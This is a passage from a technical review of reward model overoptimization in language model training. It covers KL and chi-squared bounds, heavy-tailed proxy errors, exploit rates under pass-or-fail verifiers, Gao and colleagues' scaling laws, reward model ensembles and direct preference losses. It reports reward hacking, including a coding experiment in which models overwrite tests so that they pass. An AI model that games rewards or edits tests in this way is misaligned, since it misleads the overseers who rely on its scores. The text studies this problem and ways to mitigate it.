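$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] \;\le\; R_{\max}\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

They apply it to a smoothed form of best-of-n sampling, but the inequality behind it, Pinsker's, holds for any two policies and any bounded score. It therefore limits how far gold reward can fall as well as how far proxy reward can rise. At 0.02 nats, a gold score between 0 and 1 can change by at most 0.1. At 2 nats the limit is 1, the whole range, and beyond that the inequality gives no information. Best-of-n sampling reaches 2 nats by about $n = 20$.

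Many reward models have no fixed maximum score. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proved that a limit on reward gain proportional to the square root of KL still holds if the reward has sub-Gaussian tails under the reference policy, meaning that extreme scores are at least as rare as under some normal distribution. Earlier experiments had found that reward gains grow at roughly that rate. Without a condition on the tails, the guarantee can fail completely.

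### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility of a response and $X$ is the scorer's error. They consider heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an error above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, $e^{tx}\Pr(X > x)$ goes to infinity as $x$ grows, for every $t > 0$.

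In that case, a policy can gain any amount of proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy. To construct such a policy, choose a high threshold $t$ and shift probability towards responses that score above it, until the policy produces them a fraction $c/t$ of the time. Because each scores more than $t$, together they add at least about $c$ to the average reward. The KL divergence from the reference policy is roughly $(c/t)\ln(1/\Pr(U > t))$. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so raising $t$ while keeping $c$ fixed reduces the divergence towards zero.

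The following figures use $c = 10$ and two distributions of proxy reward under the reference policy. The first has a heavy tail, $\Pr(U > x) = x^{-3}$, and the second has a light tail, $\Pr(U > x) = e^{-x}$.

| Tail | Threshold | Responses above it after the shift | KL divergence | Gain in average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 15 |
| Heavy | 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 nats | 15 |
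| Light | 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 nats | 10 |
| Light | 100,000 | 0.01% | 10.0 nats | 10 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain in proxy score takes a smaller change in the policy as the exploit becomes rarer and more extreme. If true utility is light-tailed, such a small change can hardly affect its average, so the policy ends up no more useful than the reference policy despite its high proxy score. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization fails to improve true utility, not that the policy does damage.

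This is consistent with the exploit-rate bound, since only 1% or 0.01% of the responses are exploits. KL divergence limits how often a policy hacks but not how much proxy reward each hack earns. Measuring hacking as a share of responses would therefore show almost nothing wrong with these policies, even though the gap between proxy and gold reward would show a severe failure.

The result also holds without reinforcement learning or a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues studied a procedure that keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which is how some forms of filtered fine-tuning choose their training data. If the proxy's error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold brings the average utility of the accepted responses back to its level without filtering. If the error is independent and sufficiently light-tailed, and utility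 has no upper limit, average utility grows without limit. On this account, the distribution of the proxy's errors matters more than the type of selection procedure.

The practical risk is harder to judge. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, as did the Pythia model's scores for random tokens, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score unusually high. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the Llama model and gain only 0.026 in average reward. This is good evidence against an easily found catastrophic exploit in those two models. But 16,000 samples reveal little about one-in-a-billion events, and the search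 covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

The theorem also proves only that such policies exist. It does not show that training finds them. A run that learns from its own samples would almost never encounter the heavy-tailed exploit in the first row of the table, because it initially appears in only one response in a billion. The problem cannot arise with a pass-or-fail scorer, because no response can score more than 1.

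Light tails don't guarantee a good outcome either. Kwa and colleagues' positive results require the error to be independent of true utility, which they think is false in practice. In one of their counterexamples, the scorer makes errors only on responses of middling quality, and these errors are light-tailed and average zero. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from middling responses, so stronger selection stops improving true utility. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared light-tailed, and they suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues still saw gold reward fall.

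### Chi-squared divergence

The chi-squared divergence differs from KL in averaging the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1$$

Chi-squared and KL divergence differ most for responses that the reference policy almost never gives. Raising an exploit's probability from 1% to 50% requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 24 and a KL divergence of at least 1.61 nats. If the exploit starts at 0.01%, the minimums are 2,499 and 3.91 nats. A small chi-squared divergence always implies a small KL divergence, but a small KL divergence doesn't rule out a huge chi-squared divergence.

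Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that chi-squared divergence is the right measure because it determines how well a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. The reward model is accurate on average over the reference policy's responses, on which it was trained. If $e(y)$ is its error on response $y$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

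$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|e(y)|\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e(y)^2\big]\,\big(1 + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big)}$$

The first factor under the root is the mean squared error on the reference policy's responses, which developers can estimate. The second grows as the optimized policy moves away from those responses.

KL divergence gives no equivalent guarantee, as a version of the heavy-tailed example shows. Suppose a reward model is perfect except on one exploit, which it overrates by 1,000 and which the reference policy produces once in a billion responses. Its mean squared error under the reference policy is only 0.001, so it looks excellent. But if a policy uses the exploit 1% of the time, its responses are overrated by 10 on average. That policy's KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, which doesn't reveal the problem, but its chi-squared divergence is about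 100,000, so the inequality allows an average error of up to $\sqrt{0.001 \times 100{,}000}$, which is 10.

The choice of penalty also changes how much the optimal policy can raise a response's probability. With rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and a penalty coefficient $\beta$, Huang and colleagues show that the optimal KL-regularized policy can multiply a response's probability by up to about $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$. When the penalty adds chi-squared to KL, the largest factor is about $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$. If $R_{\max}/\beta$ is 10, these factors are about 22,000 and 11. An exploit that starts at 0.01% could then make up most of the policy's responses under the KL penalty, but would stay near 0.1% with chi-squared added.

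*Correlated Proxies* uses chi-squared divergence to connect distance directly to true reward. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and measure each gain $\Delta$ over the reference policy in standard deviations $\sigma$ of that reward on the same behaviour. The theorem is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

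Suppose the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.8 and training raises proxy reward by one standard deviation. At a chi-squared divergence of 1, true reward must have risen by at least half a standard deviation. At a divergence of 4, it is only guaranteed not to have fallen by more than a quarter of a standard deviation. The same proxy gain therefore gives a weaker guarantee when the policy has moved further. Proxy gain and distance together are more informative than either alone, provided that one also knows how well the proxy correlated with true reward before training.

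In practice, chi-squared's advantage over KL looks modest for chatbots. *Correlated Proxies* trained language models against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37 on the true reward, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each penalty, KL gave 16.81 and chi-squared 16.94. These are medians over five runs. Almost all the benefit came from having a penalty, and the difference between the two penalties is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27.

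For agents that act over many steps, it mattered more whether the distance was measured between the policies' individual decisions or between the distributions of states and actions they reached. In a simulation of insulin dosing for diabetes, a policy can stay close to the reference policy in each decision, giving slightly less insulin every time, and still send the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalizing the KL divergence between decisions gave a true reward of −73.4 (in thousands), no better than the starting policy's −72.6. Penalizing the divergence between the state and action distributions gave −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with chi-squared. The two kinds of distance are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one response and stops, but a coding agent takes hundreds of actions, and small changes at each step can add up to a very different course of events.

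### A ceiling when the scorer only passes or fails

So far the limits have concerned how far a policy moves. With a pass-or-fail scorer, theory also predicts which accepted responses it moves towards. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, take as their baseline a known result about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program such as a test suite or an answer checker gives the reward. The policy that best trades expected reward against a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ is

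$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

When the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, this formula multiplies the probability of every accepted response to a prompt by the same factor. The ratio of exploits to honest solutions among accepted responses is therefore the same as in the reference policy, for any $\beta$ above zero. Weakening the penalty moves probability from rejected responses to accepted ones, so total hacking rises until the policy produces only accepted responses.

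Take the earlier example in which 20% of the reference policy's responses pass honestly, 1% pass by an exploit and 79% fail.

| Penalty coefficient β | KL divergence | Honest | Exploit | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 20% | 1% | 79% |
| 1 | 0.11 nats | 39.9% | 2.0% | 58.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.47 nats | 63.1% | 3.2% | 33.7% |
| 0.2 | 1.41 nats | 92.9% | 4.6% | 2.5% |
| Approaching 0 | 1.56 nats | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |

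The ceiling is 1 in 21, or 4.8%, the same rate that filtered fine-tuning reached when it accepted everything that passed. At their limits, the supervised and reinforcement learning procedures give the same policy. The exploit-rate bound alone would allow a rate of about 49% at 1.56 nats, ten times the ceiling. Distance is a poor predictor here because most of it comes from honest improvement.

The ceiling depends on how often honest solutions passed to begin with. If the honest rate were 0.1% instead of 20%, the ceiling would be 1 in 1.1, or 91%. If the model could not solve the problem honestly, the ceiling would be 100%. More optimization can therefore raise the exploit rate much further on hard prompts than on easy ones, even if the rate starts out the same on both.

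For this reason, figures pooled over prompts can be misleading. Suppose the honest rate is 20% on half of the prompts and 0.1% on the other half, and the exploit rate is 1% on all of them. Exploits make up 9% of all accepted responses at the start and 48% at the limit, even though their share on each prompt stays the same. The pooled share rises because the hard prompts contribute few of the accepted responses at first but eventually contribute half. The same effect raised the pooled share by 5.7 percentage points in Li and colleagues' setting, so they report averages of per-prompt shares instead.

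### What breaks the ceiling

The invariance holds only if the scorer gives every accepted response the same score. If an exploit scores half a point higher than an honest solution, a coefficient of 0.1 multiplies the exploit's odds against the honest solution by $e^{5}$, about 148. In the example, exploits would then make up 88% of accepted responses instead of 4.8%. Reward models give graded scores, so they don't cap the share of exploits in this way. The cap can also fail for a test suite if developers add a bonus for short answers and the exploits are shorter.

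Ordinary training can also depart from the optimum while the scorer stays strictly pass-or-fail. Policy gradient methods take small steps, and of two accepted responses to the same prompt, each step favours the one that is already more common. Li and colleagues give the rate for a model with separate parameters for each of $N$ prompts:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = \frac{1}{N}(\pi_1 - \pi_2)(1 - V)$$

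Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the probabilities of the two responses and $V$ is the pass rate on that prompt. This effect lowers the exploit's share below the ceiling when honest solutions start at 20% and a single exploit at 1%, but raises it above the ceiling when the exploit starts out more common.

Real models also share parameters across prompts, so an update on one prompt changes behaviour on others. Li and colleagues isolated this effect with a small transformer that multiplies single-digit numbers. The task had 64 prompts and 100 possible answers, few enough to compute every probability exactly. For each prompt, the scorer accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. Li and colleagues varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of scoring errors constant.

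Before training, exploits made up about 13% of accepted responses on the average prompt. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one prompt, training reduced that share to 2.5%. When all 64 prompts accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16%, within the margin of error of the starting value, but with three times the learning rate it rose by 60 percentage points. With GRPO, the share fell by 10 points when each wrong answer was accepted on only one prompt and rose by 66 when all prompts accepted the same one.

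Training on a prompt where the scorer accepts a wrong answer makes that answer more likely on every prompt, and training on a prompt where the scorer rejects it makes it less likely on every prompt. So the more prompts an exploit works on, the fewer there are to make it less likely, and when it works on all of them there are none. When Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer, the number of prompts sharing a wrong answer no longer mattered.

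The coding experiment with Qwen3-4B fits this account better than it fits the ceiling. The 79% of responses that passed their own tests but failed the real ones could be consistent with the ceiling, because the exploit may be the only response that passes on problems too hard for the model. The other 14% that solved the problem and still overwrote the tests are harder to explain. A plain correct solution would also have passed, so under the invariance, overwriting should have stayed as rare relative to plain solutions as it was before training. Overwriting the tests works on every problem, which is the condition that favoured amplification in the multiplication experiment. But Li and colleagues tested a two-layer model with about 100,000 parameters, introduced the wrong answers through contaminated supervised training, and present the extension to language models as a hypothesis.

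A KL penalty counteracts these departures by pulling the policy back towards the reference policy's mix of accepted responses, and whether that helps depends on the mix. When each wrong answer worked on only one prompt, training without a penalty removed exploits. Raising the coefficient to 0.3 prevented this and lowered true accuracy from 98% to 82%, so the policy that stayed closer to its reference hacked more.

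## Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling against the same reward model

Theory leaves open how far a real language model can move before its gold reward starts to fall, and whether that distance depends on the optimization method. Gao and colleagues measured the distance for PPO and best-of-n sampling, optimizing against the same reward models with each. Many later experiments on overoptimization follow their design.

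### The experiment

As in InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, the policy answered a wide range of written instructions. It had 1.2 billion parameters, and the gold reward model had 6 billion. Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized the policy against these proxies, either by PPO with no KL penalty or by best-of-n sampling with n up to 60,000 (a KL divergence of about 10 nats). They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled gold reward to a variance of 1.

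In the best-of-n runs, a weak proxy with 12 million parameters selected answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A single sample was a ramble about mussels, with a gold score of −0.52. The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado "full of sharp debris", which the proxy scored far above the sponge but the gold model scored at −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which had the highest proxy score of all. Its gold score of 0.55 was also higher than the sponge's, so the gold model evidently makes mistakes too. Scores on single questions vary erratically, and the smooth curves below appear only in averages over many questions.

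### Two fitted curves

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, which here is the SFT model. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and can vary with the proxy. Setting each derivative to zero gives the condition for the peak, which is $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$ for best-of-n and $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0$ for reinforcement learning.

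| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha / 2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold gain at the peak | $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$ | $\beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance $d$ at which the gain is gone | $\alpha / \beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum best-of-n score, but it is the distance at which the score peaks. Best-of-n loses all of its gain at 4 times the KL divergence where its score peaks, and reinforcement learning does so at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the divergence where its own score peaks.

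The following figures use invented constants to compare the curves, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n and $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.125$ for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence | n required | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | about 6 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 4 nats | about 150 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.63 |
| 9 nats | about 22,000 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
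| 16 nats | about 24 million | 0 | 0.91 |
| 81 nats | out of reach | | 1.13 (peak) |

At a KL divergence of 1 nat, best-of-n is well ahead of reinforcement learning, but by 16 nats it has lost all its gains while reinforcement learning is still improving. Most of that decline is hard to observe because each additional nat requires nearly three times as many samples.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because a flexible enough formula can fit almost any curve. The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated well from low to high KL, but Gao and colleagues had already seen the high-KL results when they chose it. It cannot be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. Replacing $\log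 d$ with $\log(1+d)$ would fix the slope, but this version extrapolated much worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula also fits direct preference methods.

### What α and β stand for

Gao and colleagues interpret the constants through Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the mildest form of the law, proxy reward is gold reward plus independent noise, so choosing a high-scoring response partly means choosing lucky noise. If both are normally distributed, each extra point of proxy reward brings on average this much gold reward:

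$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of gold reward, a two-point increase in proxy reward brings a 1.6-point increase in gold reward. This loss is proportional to the increase in proxy reward, so it can never make gold reward fall. Proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to $d$ under both methods, and Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between its slope and $\alpha$ as the size of this loss.

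They attribute most of the $\beta$ term, and therefore the fall in gold reward, to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained on ordinary answers may learn that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) supports this explanation with exact calculations for several patterns of proxy error. When the errors are among the highest-scoring responses, performance can look acceptable at small KL, but the win rate collapses as KL grows.

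Errors in ranking the worst responses matter much less. Suppose a proxy reverses the order of the worst 20% of responses but still ranks them all below the rest. Best-of-4 returns one of them only if all four samples come from that group, which happens 0.16% of the time.

In the experiment, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxies grew, while $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ barely changed. Even a small decrease in $\beta$ moves the peak of the reinforcement learning formula a long way, from 81 nats to about 400 in the invented example when $\beta$ drops from 0.125 to 0.1. A KL limit calibrated against one reward model may therefore be far too loose or far too strict for another, even with the same policy and method.

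More training data also improved the proxies, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not raise gold reward, whereas training on four times as many distinct comparisons raised it substantially.

### Why the same distance means different things

KL divergence predicted gold reward well within a single method, but not across methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n both to increase gold reward and to reduce it, and Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is "an inadequate metric for quantity of (over)optimization".

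"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" explains that best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, so its KL divergence from that policy grows with the logarithm of n. Each PPO update starts from the policy the last one produced, and without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. Its square root, $d$, is therefore roughly proportional to the number of updates, so the two are nearly interchangeable as measures of optimization strength within a single PPO run.

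Best-of-n also comes close to the best possible trade-off between KL divergence and expected proxy reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calculates that Best-of-Poisson, a variant that draws the number of samples at random, has a KL divergence within 0.007 nats of that of the policy with the best trade-off. PPO's extra KL must therefore come largely from changes that the best trade-off would not require, such as changes in style that do not affect the reward model's score.

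Best-of-n and PPO also use different information from the reward model. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the responses, so stretching the gaps between scores would not change which response it picks. PPO uses the scores themselves, so the same stretching could change what it learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but not necessarily for policy gradient training. The two methods can therefore have different outcomes with the same reward model, even apart from any difference in distance from the pretrained model.

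### Proxy reward as a common scale

Gao and colleagues also plotted gold reward against proxy reward, and on this scale the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher.

How much it helps to know which method produced a policy therefore depends on how optimization strength is measured. Knowing only that a policy is 10 nats from its starting point isn't enough to tell whether gold reward is rising or falling, because that also depends on the method. If the gain in proxy reward is known instead, knowing the method helps much less, though it still helps somewhat. The remaining difference is that reinforcement learning does worse than best-of-n early on but better at its peak.

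The results contradict the strongest form of the label account, in which only reinforcement learning produces reward hacking. Gold reward also rose and then fell under best-of-n, which uses no reinforcement learning. Best-of-n isn't supervised training either, so this is only indirect evidence about supervised methods. A model fine-tuned on the best-of-n winners would reach the same gold reward if it fit their distribution perfectly, but Gao and colleagues did not train one.

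Proxy reward rises when a policy hacks, and it has other drawbacks as a predictor. Gao and colleagues tried to model proxy scores in the same way as gold scores and could not get a satisfactory fit. Proxy scores are also meaningful only within a single reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models in a best-of-n test with up to 405 samples per prompt. After normalization, the responses chosen by the conventional reward model had the highest proxy scores of the three and the lowest gold scores.

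### Policy size and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues compared their 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion against the same proxy. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, although a larger policy might be expected to find a proxy's flaws sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. The larger policy started with higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. Under PPO, it had moved less in KL after the same number of updates, so KL predicted the peak better than the update count did. The result held with a second proxy, though two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

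"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. At a given KL divergence, gold reward was the same whatever the penalty. A larger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller distance, which affected gold reward in the same way as stopping an unpenalized run early. This is good evidence that distance predicts gold reward within PPO, since runs with different training objectives followed the same curve.

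The penalty raised the proxy reward that a policy reached at a given KL, but not the gold reward. Two PPO policies could therefore have the same KL and gold reward but different proxy rewards. KL was the better predictor of gold reward in this comparison, whereas proxy reward had been better for comparing PPO with best-of-n, so neither measure is best in general.

Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Lambert disagrees in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), writing that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL but may require more training steps. Later experiments that vary the penalty give mixed results. PPO also contains an implicit penalty for moving far from a recent version of the policy, which slows the drift from the starting point. The implicit penalty seemed to cause less overoptimization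 than the explicit one, and Gao and colleagues did not know why.

### Ensembles of reward models

If overoptimization comes from flaws in a particular reward model, combining several models with different flaws should reduce it under any optimization method. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with open models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxy reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Some experiments reversed 25% of the preference labels because human raters often disagree. The paper reproduced the rise and fall of gold reward under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, though the pattern was hard to see in best-of-n without the noisy labels.

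Each ensemble normally had five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. Coste and colleagues combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose an exploit gets a score of 7 from one model and 2 from the other four, while an honest response gets 2.5 from all five. Taking the mean would favor the exploit, which averages 3, but taking the lowest score would favor the honest response, because the exploit's lowest score is 2.

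| Rule | Exploit | Honest response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 2.5 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 2.5 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1 | 2.5 |

The mean still scores the exploit above the honest response, while the two conservative rules score it below. Similarly, in the experiments with noisy labels, best-of-n overoptimized against the mean but not against either conservative rule, even at n = 12,500. Under PPO, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated the remainder without notably reducing gold reward. With a single reward model, PPO needed a coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, which significantly reduced performance.

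Changing the scorer helped both methods, but PPO needed an additional restraint. This might reflect a real difference between the methods, or PPO may simply have optimized harder. The KL figures do not show which explanation is right. Most of the PPO runs stayed below 150 and best-of-n stopped at 8.4, but Coste and colleagues measured PPO's divergence with a different estimator, half the average squared log-ratio, which is a close approximation only when log-ratios are small. A log-ratio of 10 contributes 50 to this estimator but only 10 to the ordinary average.

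PPO and best-of-n also produced different kinds of hacked responses. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single reward model named the right one, then repeated that it was a major hub until it reached the length limit. Best-of-n gave a short answer that included an irrelevant flight from San Francisco. Best-of-n can multiply the probability of any response by at most n, so it rarely returns text that the starting policy would almost never write. PPO has no such limit. The optimization method may therefore help predict which exploits appear, even where it does little to predict how much they reduce the gold reward.

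Among five reward models trained on the same data, best-of-n did not overoptimize the one with the highest validation loss but did overoptimize others with lower losses. This result counts against the idea that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust, for which Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence. The same method at the same distance can therefore produce different outcomes just because the reward model used a different random seed.

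Ensembles do not always prevent overoptimization. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that PPO against the lowest score in an ensemble still overoptimized on a smaller dataset, as ordinary PPO did. It attributes this to proxy reward models that were less accurate because they had less data. Taking the lowest score cannot help if every model in the ensemble makes the same mistake.

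Fine-tuning can also make a reward model conservative without an ensemble. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a reward model to give low scores to the responses that best-of-n sampling would select using that model, while still agreeing with the human preference data. On a summarization task, this raised best-of-n's win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. PPO against the fine-tuned model, with no KL penalty, produced a policy that performed well despite a high KL divergence from the dataset's responses.

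### Beyond the original setting

Gao and colleagues were cautious about how well their curves would generalize. They ran their experiments mainly in one environment, though results in a second looked similar, and mostly used default PPO settings. Because a gold model supplied the labels, the experiments also left out any mismatch between human ratings and what people actually want. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. Smooth curves may also fail to predict the sudden spread of a single exploit, such as overwriting a test function.

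Later papers found the same rise and fall of gold reward with other models and scorers. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced it under PPO with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model from a different model family. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found it in reinforcement learning against rubrics, which list criteria that a response should meet. On health questions unlike those used in training, gold reward peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and was lower by update 600, while proxy reward rose to 72%. In a science version of the experiment, gold reward fell 22 percentage points from its peak.

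Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, replaced the numerical reward model with a language model that compared two stories and chose the better one. They used online DPO, a direct preference method that keeps collecting new responses from the current policy. A larger judge served as the gold model, and they converted its pairwise verdicts into Elo ratings. Training a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before answering raised its agreement with the gold model from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy optimized against the trained judge peaked at 803 Elo but fell to 501 by update 460, when the policy optimized against the untrained judge was at 542.

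The more accurate judge led to a better peak but a worse final result, so neither the judge's accuracy nor the number of updates alone was enough to predict the outcome. However, the ratings depend on a learned gold judge, and a limited check with another judge was inconclusive.

Retraining the reward model as the policy moves is another way to keep it reliable. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to predict the benefit. If a policy covers distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, gold reward should rise by an extra $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$. The prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant and that the distances add up. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of retraining, each followed by PPO. Unlike in Gao and colleagues' scheme, some versions restarted from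 the SFT model each round.

Overoptimization shrank over the rounds, and training each reward model on the preference data from all rounds so far worked best. A little overoptimization remained after the fourth round under every design. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early overoptimization, so the result depended on a policy's training history as well as its distance from the pretrained model.

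Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy should move given the amount of preference data behind the reward model. In their theoretical model, a policy within a KL budget of $K$ nats, using $M$ relevant comparisons, can gain gold reward roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Doubling the number of comparisons adds about 0.7 nats, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by about 40%. Exceeding this budget brings no more gain and risks overoptimization.

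The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. It compared best-of-n with an idealized form of reinforcement learning, which reweighted the sampled responses to approximate the best policy under a KL penalty. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the predicted growth of peak gold reward explained 99.2% of the variation for best-of-n and 99.1% for idealized reinforcement learning. The data cannot clearly distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$ in that setting, but they rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$.

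The close agreement between the methods suggests that much of the difference Gao and colleagues saw comes from how PPO reaches its policy, rather than from the reinforcement learning objective. But Aouad and colleagues trained no policy, and PPO gains much less reward per unit of KL, so their KL budgets should not be used as limits for a PPO run.

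## Overoptimization under supervised losses

The results for PPO and best-of-n sampling may not apply to direct preference methods and filtered fine-tuning, which use supervised losses. If a supervised loss protected against reward hacking, both should overoptimize much less than PPO.

### Direct preference losses

Direct preference methods start from the policy that best trades reward against a KL penalty, $\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

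$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \text{constant}$$

A direct preference method puts this expression into the loss that would normally train a reward model. The policy then serves as its own reward model, and researchers call the log-ratio term its implicit reward. For a pair in which the judge preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the constant cancels and only a difference remains:

$$\rho = \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

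Training minimizes the average of $g(\beta\rho)$ over all pairs. A smaller $\beta$ allows a larger departure from the reference policy. DPO, IPO and SLiC differ only in the function $g$.

| Method | $g(z)$ | Behaviour as ρ grows |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log \sigma(z)$, with σ the logistic function | keeps falling |
| IPO | $(z-1)^2$ | falls until ρ = 1/β, then rises |
| SLiC | $\max(0, 1-z)$ | falls until ρ = 1/β, then stays at zero |

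At $\beta = 0.1$, the IPO loss reaches its minimum at $\rho = 10$, where training has multiplied the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by about 22,000.

### Win rate against distance

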